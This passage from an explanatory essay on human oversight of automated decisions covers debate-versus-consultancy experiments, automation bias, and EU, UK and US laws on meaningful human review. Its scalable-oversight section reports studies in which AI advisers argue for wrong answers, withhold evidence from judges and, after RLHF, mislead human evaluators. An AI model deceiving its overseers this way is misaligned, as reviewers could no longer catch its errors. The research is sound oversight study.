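| Defective changes later reverted | 2 | 4 |
| Revert rate | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 30%, and the number of defects left in the program has risen from two to ten, but the revert rate hasn't changed. The example assumes that developers notice a smaller share of the merged defects than before, which could happen if they know the code less well. The share of proposed changes that the team merges has risen only slightly, from 94% to 97%.

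A flat revert rate is evidence against the fear that agents fill programs with code that plainly doesn't work, because developers would quickly notice and remove such code. It is much weaker evidence that silent defects are rare. For example, billing code that ignores refunds can go unnoticed until a customer complains. Even then, the team may ask an agent to write a correction instead of reverting the original change, in which case the defect never appears in the revert rate.

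## Judges who must decide without reading the source

A company can rarely measure how many defects its code reviewers miss, because it would need a complete list of the defects. AI researchers avoid this problem by testing people on questions with known answers. They ask a judge a question about a long story she is not allowed to read. Advisers who have the story argue for an answer, and she decides whether to believe them.

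The researchers want to know how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem they call scalable oversight. Much like a reviewer with a summary queue, the judge depends on somebody else's account of a record, and that account may be wrong.

### One adviser or two

In the format called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assign the answer at random, so the adviser defends a wrong answer about half the time. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and can attack each other's claims. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, arguing that it rewards honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

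*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. Most of the reviewers in the earlier sections were also in one, although few of them could question the system.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy. Their 19 participants, mostly students from New York University's debate team, served as both advisers and judges. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters and were science fiction, so general knowledge was little help. In a debate, each adviser could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of word-for-word quotation. A consultant could write twice as much. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow.

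After every turn, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either continued or stopped. Her score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6, so it pays to admit doubt.

### Why Pashkov sold the guns

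One of the stories, "The Cool War", is about a Russian spy named Pashkov who sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The judges had to decide whether he did this to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans (answer A, which is correct) or to have them cause trouble for the Americans (answer B).

In the debate, B's adviser quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." A's adviser quoted a later passage in which the Cubans, now under arrest, say that a fat little Russian framed them. The judge put 70% on B. A's adviser then quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat, and the judge moved to 60% for A. In the third round, A's adviser quoted a sentence where Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car. The judge noticed that B's adviser had not contested any of this and finished at 99% for A.

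A different judge questioned a consultant who had to defend B. The consultant kept returning to the remark about the United States. The consultant also quoted the sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never revealed that Pashkov leaves it in the car, even while quoting a sentence from only a few lines after that. When the judge asked what somebody defending A would cite, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest and called A a "tough sell". The judge asked to see the beginning and end of the story, which didn't help. After 11 rounds the judge chose B with 60% confidence, suspecting that the consultant was hiding evidence.

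Michael and colleagues picked this example because the two judges reached different verdicts, so it shows how a debate can help but not how often it does.

### From no benefit to 88%

The earliest experiments with these stories found that reading arguments for both answers did not help people choose the right one. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story. With the story alone, their accuracy was 63% to 70%, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. It was 72% to 74% when they also saw short excerpts chosen by writers who had read the whole story. Adding a written argument for each answer lowered accuracy slightly, to between 68% and 72%.

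A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. Judges answered correctly 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. But judges in both experiments could search the story, and writers had prepared the arguments in advance, so nobody could answer a judge's question.

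Michael and colleagues removed the judges' access to the story and let them question the advisers. The judges then reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

Judges in consultancies were right 74% of the time on average, but they did much worse with dishonest consultants than with honest ones. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time, so judges caught only 60%, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. To average 74%, judges must have believed about 88% of the honest consultants. The average score in consultancies was −1.24, so a typical judge would have done better to answer 50% and stop immediately. The average score in debates was −0.89.

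Judges saw more of the story in consultancies (5.8%) than in debates (3.5%), but the extra text helped little when a dishonest consultant had chosen it. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater.

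In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human advisers with language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Michael and colleagues had found no such advantage for debate with the older GPT-4, which was bad at defending wrong answers and often repeated quotations it had already used.

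Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. An AI judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The researchers suggest that models trained to be honest start out weak at arguing for wrong answers, so they have more room to improve at it. If people respond the same way, a better-written explanation in a summary queue could make wrong decisions harder to stop.

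*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, using weaker AI models instead of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But when the judge had access to the same material as the advisers, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

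Part of debate's advantage may come simply from the judge hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge answered 82.5% of the easier questions correctly after debates and 73.5% after hearing one consultant. It reached 82.2% after hearing two consultants, one for each answer, who did not respond to each other. Rebuttal seemed to matter more on hard questions, where the judge's accuracy was 65.7% with debate, 62.0% with two consultants and 56.7% with one.

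### Stronger advisers in 2025 and 2026

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later tested debate on factual questions that people may already have opinions about. Debate again beat consultancy with both human and AI judges, and the human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as adviser. The questions covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy in the 1970s, and the researchers made sure that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The advisers had no text that the judges lacked. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

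This is weaker support for debate than it seems. The debate group started below 50%, and people who were guessing could have moved towards 50% just by answering again. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the nine-point gap in final accuracy. Still, the result is no evidence that a single adviser becomes easier to judge as models improve.

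*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined a single AI trying to change people's minds. The AI was equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of their answer, but relatively less persuasive for false claims when they were already confident of the truth. A judge who hasn't read the story usually starts out unsure, as does a reviewer who knows only a case's summary.

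AI judges responded differently to the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An organisation therefore can't assume that adding a weaker model as judge will fix its human review.

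*Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that training a model on human approval can make evaluators accept more of its wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites the paper.

### What a verified quotation proves

A verified quotation gives the judge a small piece of the source that the adviser could not have invented. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story's words exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Without such a check, an adviser could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

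Khan and colleagues tested this with an AI judge. It was most accurate when advisers could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue, because any freely written text helped the advisers who were defending wrong answers. The online workers in the 2022 experiment also did better with excerpts, and adding arguments did not improve their results further. The judges of AI-written traces in the previous section had linked screenshots, which are similar to excerpts, but often relied on the agent's account instead.

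The check covers only a quotation's wording. Pashkov's remark about the United States is a genuine quotation, but it supports the wrong answer, and the judge needed the sentence about the stolen car to see why it was misleading. An opponent in a debate has a motive to supply that sentence, whereas the judge in a consultancy has to ask for it without knowing that it exists.

In the insurance claim described at the beginning, an adviser defending the denial could truthfully quote the prescription record, and an opponent could answer with one line from the doctor's letter about the rash. The reviewer would then have the decisive evidence without reading the whole file, as long as the opponent had read it.

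### Evidence that nobody can quote

A quotation cannot show that something is missing from the record. One question in Parrish and colleagues' second experiment was about the main concern of an alien ship, and the wrong answer was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. The best argument against this answer was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no excerpt can prove. A writer defending the wrong answer claimed that the context made bounty hunters likely. Anyone with the full text could check for a mention in seconds.

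Debate helps judges check claims that something is missing from a source they cannot read, because an opponent can refute a false claim with a single quotation. If the opponent quotes nothing, the judge can treat that silence as evidence that the claim is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the opponent has searched. Suppose the judge thinks a contrary passage is as likely to exist as not, and the opponent finds such passages 80% of the time. Silence then raises the probability that there is no such passage from 50% to 83% (0.5 divided by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). If the opponent finds only half of them, the probability rises to 67%. If the judge hears only from a consultant who would conceal the passage, silence leaves the probability at 50%.

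In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest consultants learned that when a judge asked for evidence supporting the other answer, they could reply that the story contained none. Judges learned to ask instead for evidence *against* the other answer, which was harder to dodge.

Judges face a different problem when the evidence is spread over a whole record. Suppose an insurer's system underpays claims from one town by a few dollars each. Each claim looks plausible by itself, and quoting three of them would not show the pattern, though a table of all of them might. Michael and colleagues say debate may fail when an answer rests on expert intuition or other knowledge drawn from many examples, because the debater may be unable to explain the reasons briefly. The questions they chose took more than a sentence or two of context to answer, but advisers could still settle them with a few excerpts.

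An argument can also be too long to check even when all of it is available. In earlier physics debates run by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that neither side could confidently identify the wrong one. Michael and colleagues did not find this a serious problem in debates about the stories, where a debater can often answer a false claim by quoting the text.

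### How claims and code differ from stories

The judges' task differs from a summary queue mainly in how often the adviser is wrong. Judges knew that a consultant had an even chance of defending the wrong answer, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Suppose a reviewer were equally suspicious of a queue of 400 decisions, eight of them wrong. With the judges' success rates of 60% against dishonest consultants and 88% with honest ones, she would reject about five wrong decisions and 47 correct ones. Only about one in 11 of her rejections would be justified. A reviewer who noticed this would probably become less suspicious, and would then catch fewer errors.

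The judges also had more time. They could ask questions over several rounds and were paid by the hour, while Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. The story always contained the answer, and the researchers used questions on which people with unlimited time had agreed. A medical file can leave out an illness or contain errors. If a doctor has signed a note with a false diagnosis of diabetes, an adviser can quote it accurately and the software will verify the quotation. Two honest doctors who have read the same file can also disagree about whether a treatment was necessary, because the answer may depend on a policy and on medical judgement.

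Reviewers can run code, which gives them a kind of evidence that a story can't. A test that exposes a defect, such as the equal charge and refund in the billing task, serves the same purpose as a verified quotation, because the developer can check the result without trusting whoever suggested the test. Michael and colleagues expect debates about programs to need software that runs the code. But the problem of absence remains, because a program that passes a thousand tests could still fail on another input.

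## What the law counts as real human review

Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, who could keep asking questions until they were ready to decide, an employee clearing a queue gets only the evidence and time her employer gives her. Laws in Europe and the United States now limit the employer's discretion over both. A company that claims a person made a decision may have to show what that person examined and whether she could have decided otherwise.

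Some laws regulate only decisions made without real human involvement, which gives companies a reason to claim that a person was involved. Others require human review before a company acts, or let people demand it after a refusal.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them or when the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

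The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, said in its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a decision can be "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a person took part in it. A company therefore can't escape the article by paying somebody to click "approve". Under the guidelines, oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

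Taken literally, the last condition would rule out many summary queues. The reviewer of the rash patient's claim had the authority to pay it and was presumably competent to read a doctor's letter, but she never opened the file. However, the guidelines don't bind courts, and don't specify how long a review should take or how a company should prove it happened.

### Uber's fraud reviewers in Kraków

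Uber lacked proof of real human review when drivers from Britain and Portugal sued it in Amsterdam. It had deactivated their accounts because it suspected fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious patterns, which a team in Kraków investigated under an internal protocol. Two employees had to agree before Uber ended a driver's contract. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was real human involvement.

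The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Staff had decided remotely, without first hearing the drivers, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the staff had.

Uber lost because it held the information about its own review and produced too little of it. The court did not need evidence that the staff had clicked without looking. In the Cigna case, by contrast, three patients could not sue over PxDx because Cigna held the records and the patients had no evidence to counter them.

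Uber required two employees to agree, but its process still did not count as real human review. Skitka's experiments suggest that a second reviewer may add little, since students working in pairs made as many errors as students working alone. A hearing could add more, because a driver may know something that isn't in the file. For example, if his phone lost its signal in a tunnel, his route might look faked to the software and to everyone who reviewed its output.

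### When the score counts as the decision

The EU Court of Justice considered a different defence in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it merely produced scores, while the banks made the decisions.

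The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law, because the applicant would have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank generally doesn't know.

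The test is how strongly the outcome depends on the score, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal. But a pattern of refusals is ambiguous evidence, as the Polish override rate was, because loan officers who read every application might usually agree with the score. The judgment also concerned a score that one company sold to another, and applying it to a score used inside a single organisation would extend the ruling.

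### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk, whether or not the decisions are solely automated. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and welfare benefits. Article 14 sets out what the oversight involves.

Its first paragraph requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The second paragraph defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

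The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, described as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
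- intervene, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

A fifth paragraph applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

The statute is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy for it. In Skitka's experiment, training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The duty to make the output interpretable may help more, if providers meet it by showing which evidence went into a score and which was left out.

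Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says who the overseer is or how the job should work. The first complaint is only half right, because Article 26 does identify who must fill the job. But the law doesn't say how many cases one overseer may handle, so an employer could appoint a well-trained person and give her 400 cases a day.

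The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a European army's version of Lavender.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

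Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The government can also specify in regulations that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count. Privacy International argues that when the Home Office uses its IPIC tool, human involvement may sometimes be too small to meet this test.

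The Act also relaxed the restriction. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by computer alone, provided they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies can now admit that a decision was automated and offer a review afterwards, so they have less to gain from pretending that a person made it. A careful review on request may help the person affected more than a quick click of approval beforehand, although only people who ask will get a review.

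### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations define human involvement in automated decisions. The rules on these decisions have a compliance date of 1 January 2027 and apply when a business uses technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making in fields such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. According to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

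A business whose reviewers meet all three conditions falls outside these rules. Otherwise, it generally has to let people opt out of the automated process. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the business can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The definition sets no minimum time for review.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act is harder to avoid by adding human review. The state passed it in May 2026 to replace an earlier AI law that had never taken effect. The act covers automated outputs that "materially influence" important decisions about a person, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the act has no general exception for decisions a human has reviewed.

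The Colorado Department of Law had to define when an output is too minor to count, and in August its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two options. Under the first, an output was too minor only if it was a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" factor. It also mattered whether the decider "saw the primary evidence, or only the ADMT output" (ADMT is the Act's abbreviation for the technology). A judgement recorded before she saw the output could show that she had decided independently. The second option exempted any output that was not a "substantial factor", and gave more weight to the decider's expertise, her authority and the other information she had studied. A hiring manager who gave a score a tenth of the weight in her decision would probably have triggered the Act under the first option but might not have under the second.

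The department adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes their central provision. If a system produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output influenced the outcome. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information, had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so, and had the expertise and authority to conduct their own review. Evidence that the decision went against the output also counts.

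In one example from the rules, a hiring manager sees each candidate's score but also interviews the candidates and reads their work samples. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. According to Staney, a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer who ranks several hundred applicants by computer and mainly interviews those at the top. Suppose there are 300 applicants and the manager interviews 20. Even if she studies those 20 carefully, that is no evidence that she independently reviewed the other 280, whose applications she never opened. In the catch-rate formula, the ranking determined which records she opened.

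Each rejected applicant covered by the Act must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, and under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" the reviewer. That ban may be hard to enforce. McClune mentions a report by 404 Media that several contractors hired to grade an OpenAI model's answers lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading.

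At ten minutes per application, reading all 280 would take about 47 hours. If 5% of the applicants asked for a review, the same share that Cigna expected to appeal, the reviews would take less than two and a half hours. Offering reviews on request takes the employer little time because few people are likely to ask, and errors in the other applications would stay hidden. The Act also limits the right to what is commercially reasonable, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules specify when a company can decline.

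Another weakness is that the employer is the first to judge whether its review was good enough. If it decides it can rebut the presumption, it may conclude that it owes the applicant no explanation, and she may never learn enough to challenge that. She can't sue under the Act either, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Business groups consider the presumption too broad. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to narrow the presumption to the wording of the statute.

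The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the adopted rules still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication before becoming final. Elon Musk's company xAI is also challenging the Act in court, and an order in that case bars the state from enforcing it until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion.

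### Summaries that fall outside the rules

Colorado's law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. That makes sense for a program that puts applications in alphabetical order, but a summary can determine the outcome of a case even if it contains no score. If a program had condensed the rash patient's 40 pages into an accurate paragraph that left out the letter, the reviewer would have denied the claim just as readily.

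The exclusion may be narrower than it looks. One of the department's August proposals treated any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, and an inference could trigger the Act. GPT-4's remark about a patient's "worsening control" of diabetes seems to fit that definition, though an omitted sentence is harder to fit into it.

The EU AI Act has a similar gap. A system in one of its listed fields can fall outside the high-risk category if it only performs a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so most tools that score individuals remain high-risk.

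Colorado's Act would also exempt several of the organisations in the earlier cases. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that the Act generally exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, and doesn't apply to state and local governments. Health insurers are normally covered by HIPAA, and a child-welfare hotline is usually part of a government.

### Laws for doctors who deny claims

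California's SB 1120, which has applied to health insurers since January 2025, provides that an algorithm "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other health professional competent in the clinical issues involved may make that decision. That reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

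Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Approving 50 denials at a time would be hard to reconcile with Arizona's requirement of individual review. A director who saw only billing codes would struggle to meet California's requirement to consider the patient's history. Both laws address the reported weaknesses of Cigna's process more directly than a general ban on automated decisions would. But neither sets a minimum review time, and state insurance law generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, because ERISA overrides it.

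| Rule | Evidence the reviewer should examine | Knowledge and authority | Time for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | All relevant data | Competence and authority to change the decision | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not specified, but she must be able to interpret the output | Competence, training and authority | Not specified |
| California privacy regulations | The output and other relevant information | Can interpret the output and change the decision | Not specified |
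| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | Substantial information besides the output | Expertise and authority to conduct her own review | What is reasonably necessary |
| California SB 1120 | The provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Not specified |
| Arizona HB 2175 | More than somebody else's recommendation | A medical director using independent judgement | Not specified |

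### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty or controversial systems seem safe enough to use.

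Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment is strong evidence for his first point. The radiologists' review would probably pass most of the tests in the table, yet even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. A law can therefore give reviewers access and authority without ensuring that their decisions are accurate.

But Allegheny County's call workers, who had records, time and experience, overrode the tool's wrong labels more often than its correct ones. Green's claim is therefore too strong if it means that people can't oversee algorithms at all. The conditions lawmakers list seem to help, though they don't guarantee a good result.

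Allegheny County also illustrates his second point. County officials responded to research on the tool's racial disparities by saying that workers could always override it. That answer defended the county's decisions but not the tool. In Poland, the clerks' power to refuse a profile likewise did not change scoring rules that treated women differently from men.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. This would move the main decision from a clerk who sees one profile to an institution that can examine thousands. It would also be slow, and good evidence about oversight may not exist before anyone has used the system.

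### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes another danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where attention centred on the operators and the pilots although the systems' design had contributed.

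A reviewer who works from a summary queue can easily end up taking the blame for the system's mistakes. Her name is in the log, but the log may not show that she had 11 seconds per decision or that the summary left out page 31. Requiring her to have authority can make this worse, because an employer can later say she was free to reject the result.

How much legal blame a reviewer bears depends on who has duties under the law. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, and those organisations pay the fines for breaching them. Colorado's law also places its duties on businesses. Laws that require a doctor's own judgement are riskier for the doctor, who could lose her licence, but that risk also gives her a reason to refuse a workload that makes judgement impossible. Whichever law applies, an employer can still discipline a reviewer.

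### What a named decider makes possible

Abolishing human review would not answer either objection, since patients and applicants need someone they can appeal to. A named decider can explain a refusal, answer questions under oath and reverse the result. In the Cigna case, patients had a legal claim because they alleged that an algorithm had made decisions their plans promised a medical director would make. They could not have made that argument if the plans had promised only a decision by Cigna.

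A court can also use the signer's name to connect cases. One person's denial looks like an isolated mistake, but when the same director has signed 60,000 denials in a month, the court can ask how she made them. This helps shift attention from the director to the employer who set her workload, if the court can obtain the records.

Rules can make companies keep such records, and the Uber ruling and Colorado's presumption both press them to do so. A log of which files a reviewer opened and how long she spent on each could show that she had no realistic chance to disagree. That would protect her from unfair blame and expose a token review. The log is imperfect evidence, because a file can stay open while nobody reads it, and a reviewer who reads every page may still defer to the score.

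None of the laws in the table sets a minimum catch rate. Uber could have documented its staff's training, the files they opened and their freedom to reject a fraud flag, and still not have known what share of wrongful flags they had stopped. Green's proposal comes closer to requiring that figure, since an agency could hardly show that its oversight works without testing reviewers on cases where the algorithm was wrong.

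## Review designs that have been tested

An organisation that had to prove its reviewers catch errors, as Green proposes, would probably want to improve their working conditions first. It could make it easier for reviewers to disagree with the AI, change what they see or when they see it, or send them fewer cases. Researchers have tested several of these changes, mostly in experiments where participants had less at stake than a doctor or a welfare officer.

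### The effort of disagreeing

Approving a row in a queue usually takes one click, but rejecting it often takes more work. British immigration officials, for example, reportedly have to write an explanation. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such extra work in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Each participant saw ten tables, one at a time, and marked the value claimed beside each as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the claims themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

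They varied three conditions at random. Some participants only had to mark a value as incorrect, while others also had to type the correct one. The claims in the first three tables were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, by finishing among the most accurate tenth. The results come from the other seven tables, where four claims were incorrect.

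Participants who had to type the right value rejected fewer claims, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

So the extra work made people miss more errors without making them less accurate overall. In an invented example that fits these results, the requirement lowers the share of wrong claims that people reject from 70% to 67%, and the share of right claims they reject from 39% to 30%. In a queue of 400 decisions a day with eight errors, that would prevent about 35 mistaken overrides a day and let through about one more error every four days. Some employers would accept that trade. Others could let the reviewer flag a doubt with one click and ask a colleague to work out the right answer, which would take up the colleague's time. Beck and colleagues did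 not test this arrangement.

The kind of error mattered far more than the extra typing. Participants caught 82% of values with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that broke the rules for what to count, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Neither the bonus nor the first three tables made a meaningful difference. The researchers suggest participants may already have been doing their best, or the bonus may have been too small.

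Among participants who had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, those who distrusted it missed fewer errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct values. More than half of the claims in this test were wrong. Where only 2% are wrong, sceptics' mistaken rejections would matter much more, so this result alone does not show that employers should hire them.

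### Written explanations

An explanation can help a reviewer if it contains a claim she can check. However, a language model asked to explain its recommendation usually produces plausible text whether or not the recommendation is right.

Researchers from Harvard Business School and the University of Washington tested such explanations on real work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues asked 228 people to screen 48 entries in a competition for ideas to improve global health and decide which met the minimum standard for the next round. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 72 of the screeners were experts. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with that recommendation and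 a written rationale.

The rationale did not change how often screeners followed the AI on objective criteria, which they could check against facts. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else. Across all 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI made better decisions than those without it, but the rationale did not improve them further.

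A newer version of the paper is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations without rationales improved decisions, while recommendations with them did not. The rationales led screeners to reject more ideas that an expert panel wanted to advance. The study judged decisions by how closely they matched that panel's, and the panel could itself misjudge an unusual idea. Boussioux said in Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver’s Seat?* that the AI did not save time for the experts who used it, because they examined its suggestions closely.

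*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small benefit from explanations, which raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, or accuracy by two to four percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit therefore seems to have come from people accepting more of the right advice, which does not raise the catch rate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely somewhat more on the AI's predictions but had no substantial effect on accuracy, however persuasive they were.

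One reason may be that people read the explanation instead of the evidence. In an eye-tracking study of nurse scheduling, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants given explanations looked at them and paid less attention to the shift plan they were supposed to judge. However, they did not accept more of the AI's advice, and three never noticed the explanations.

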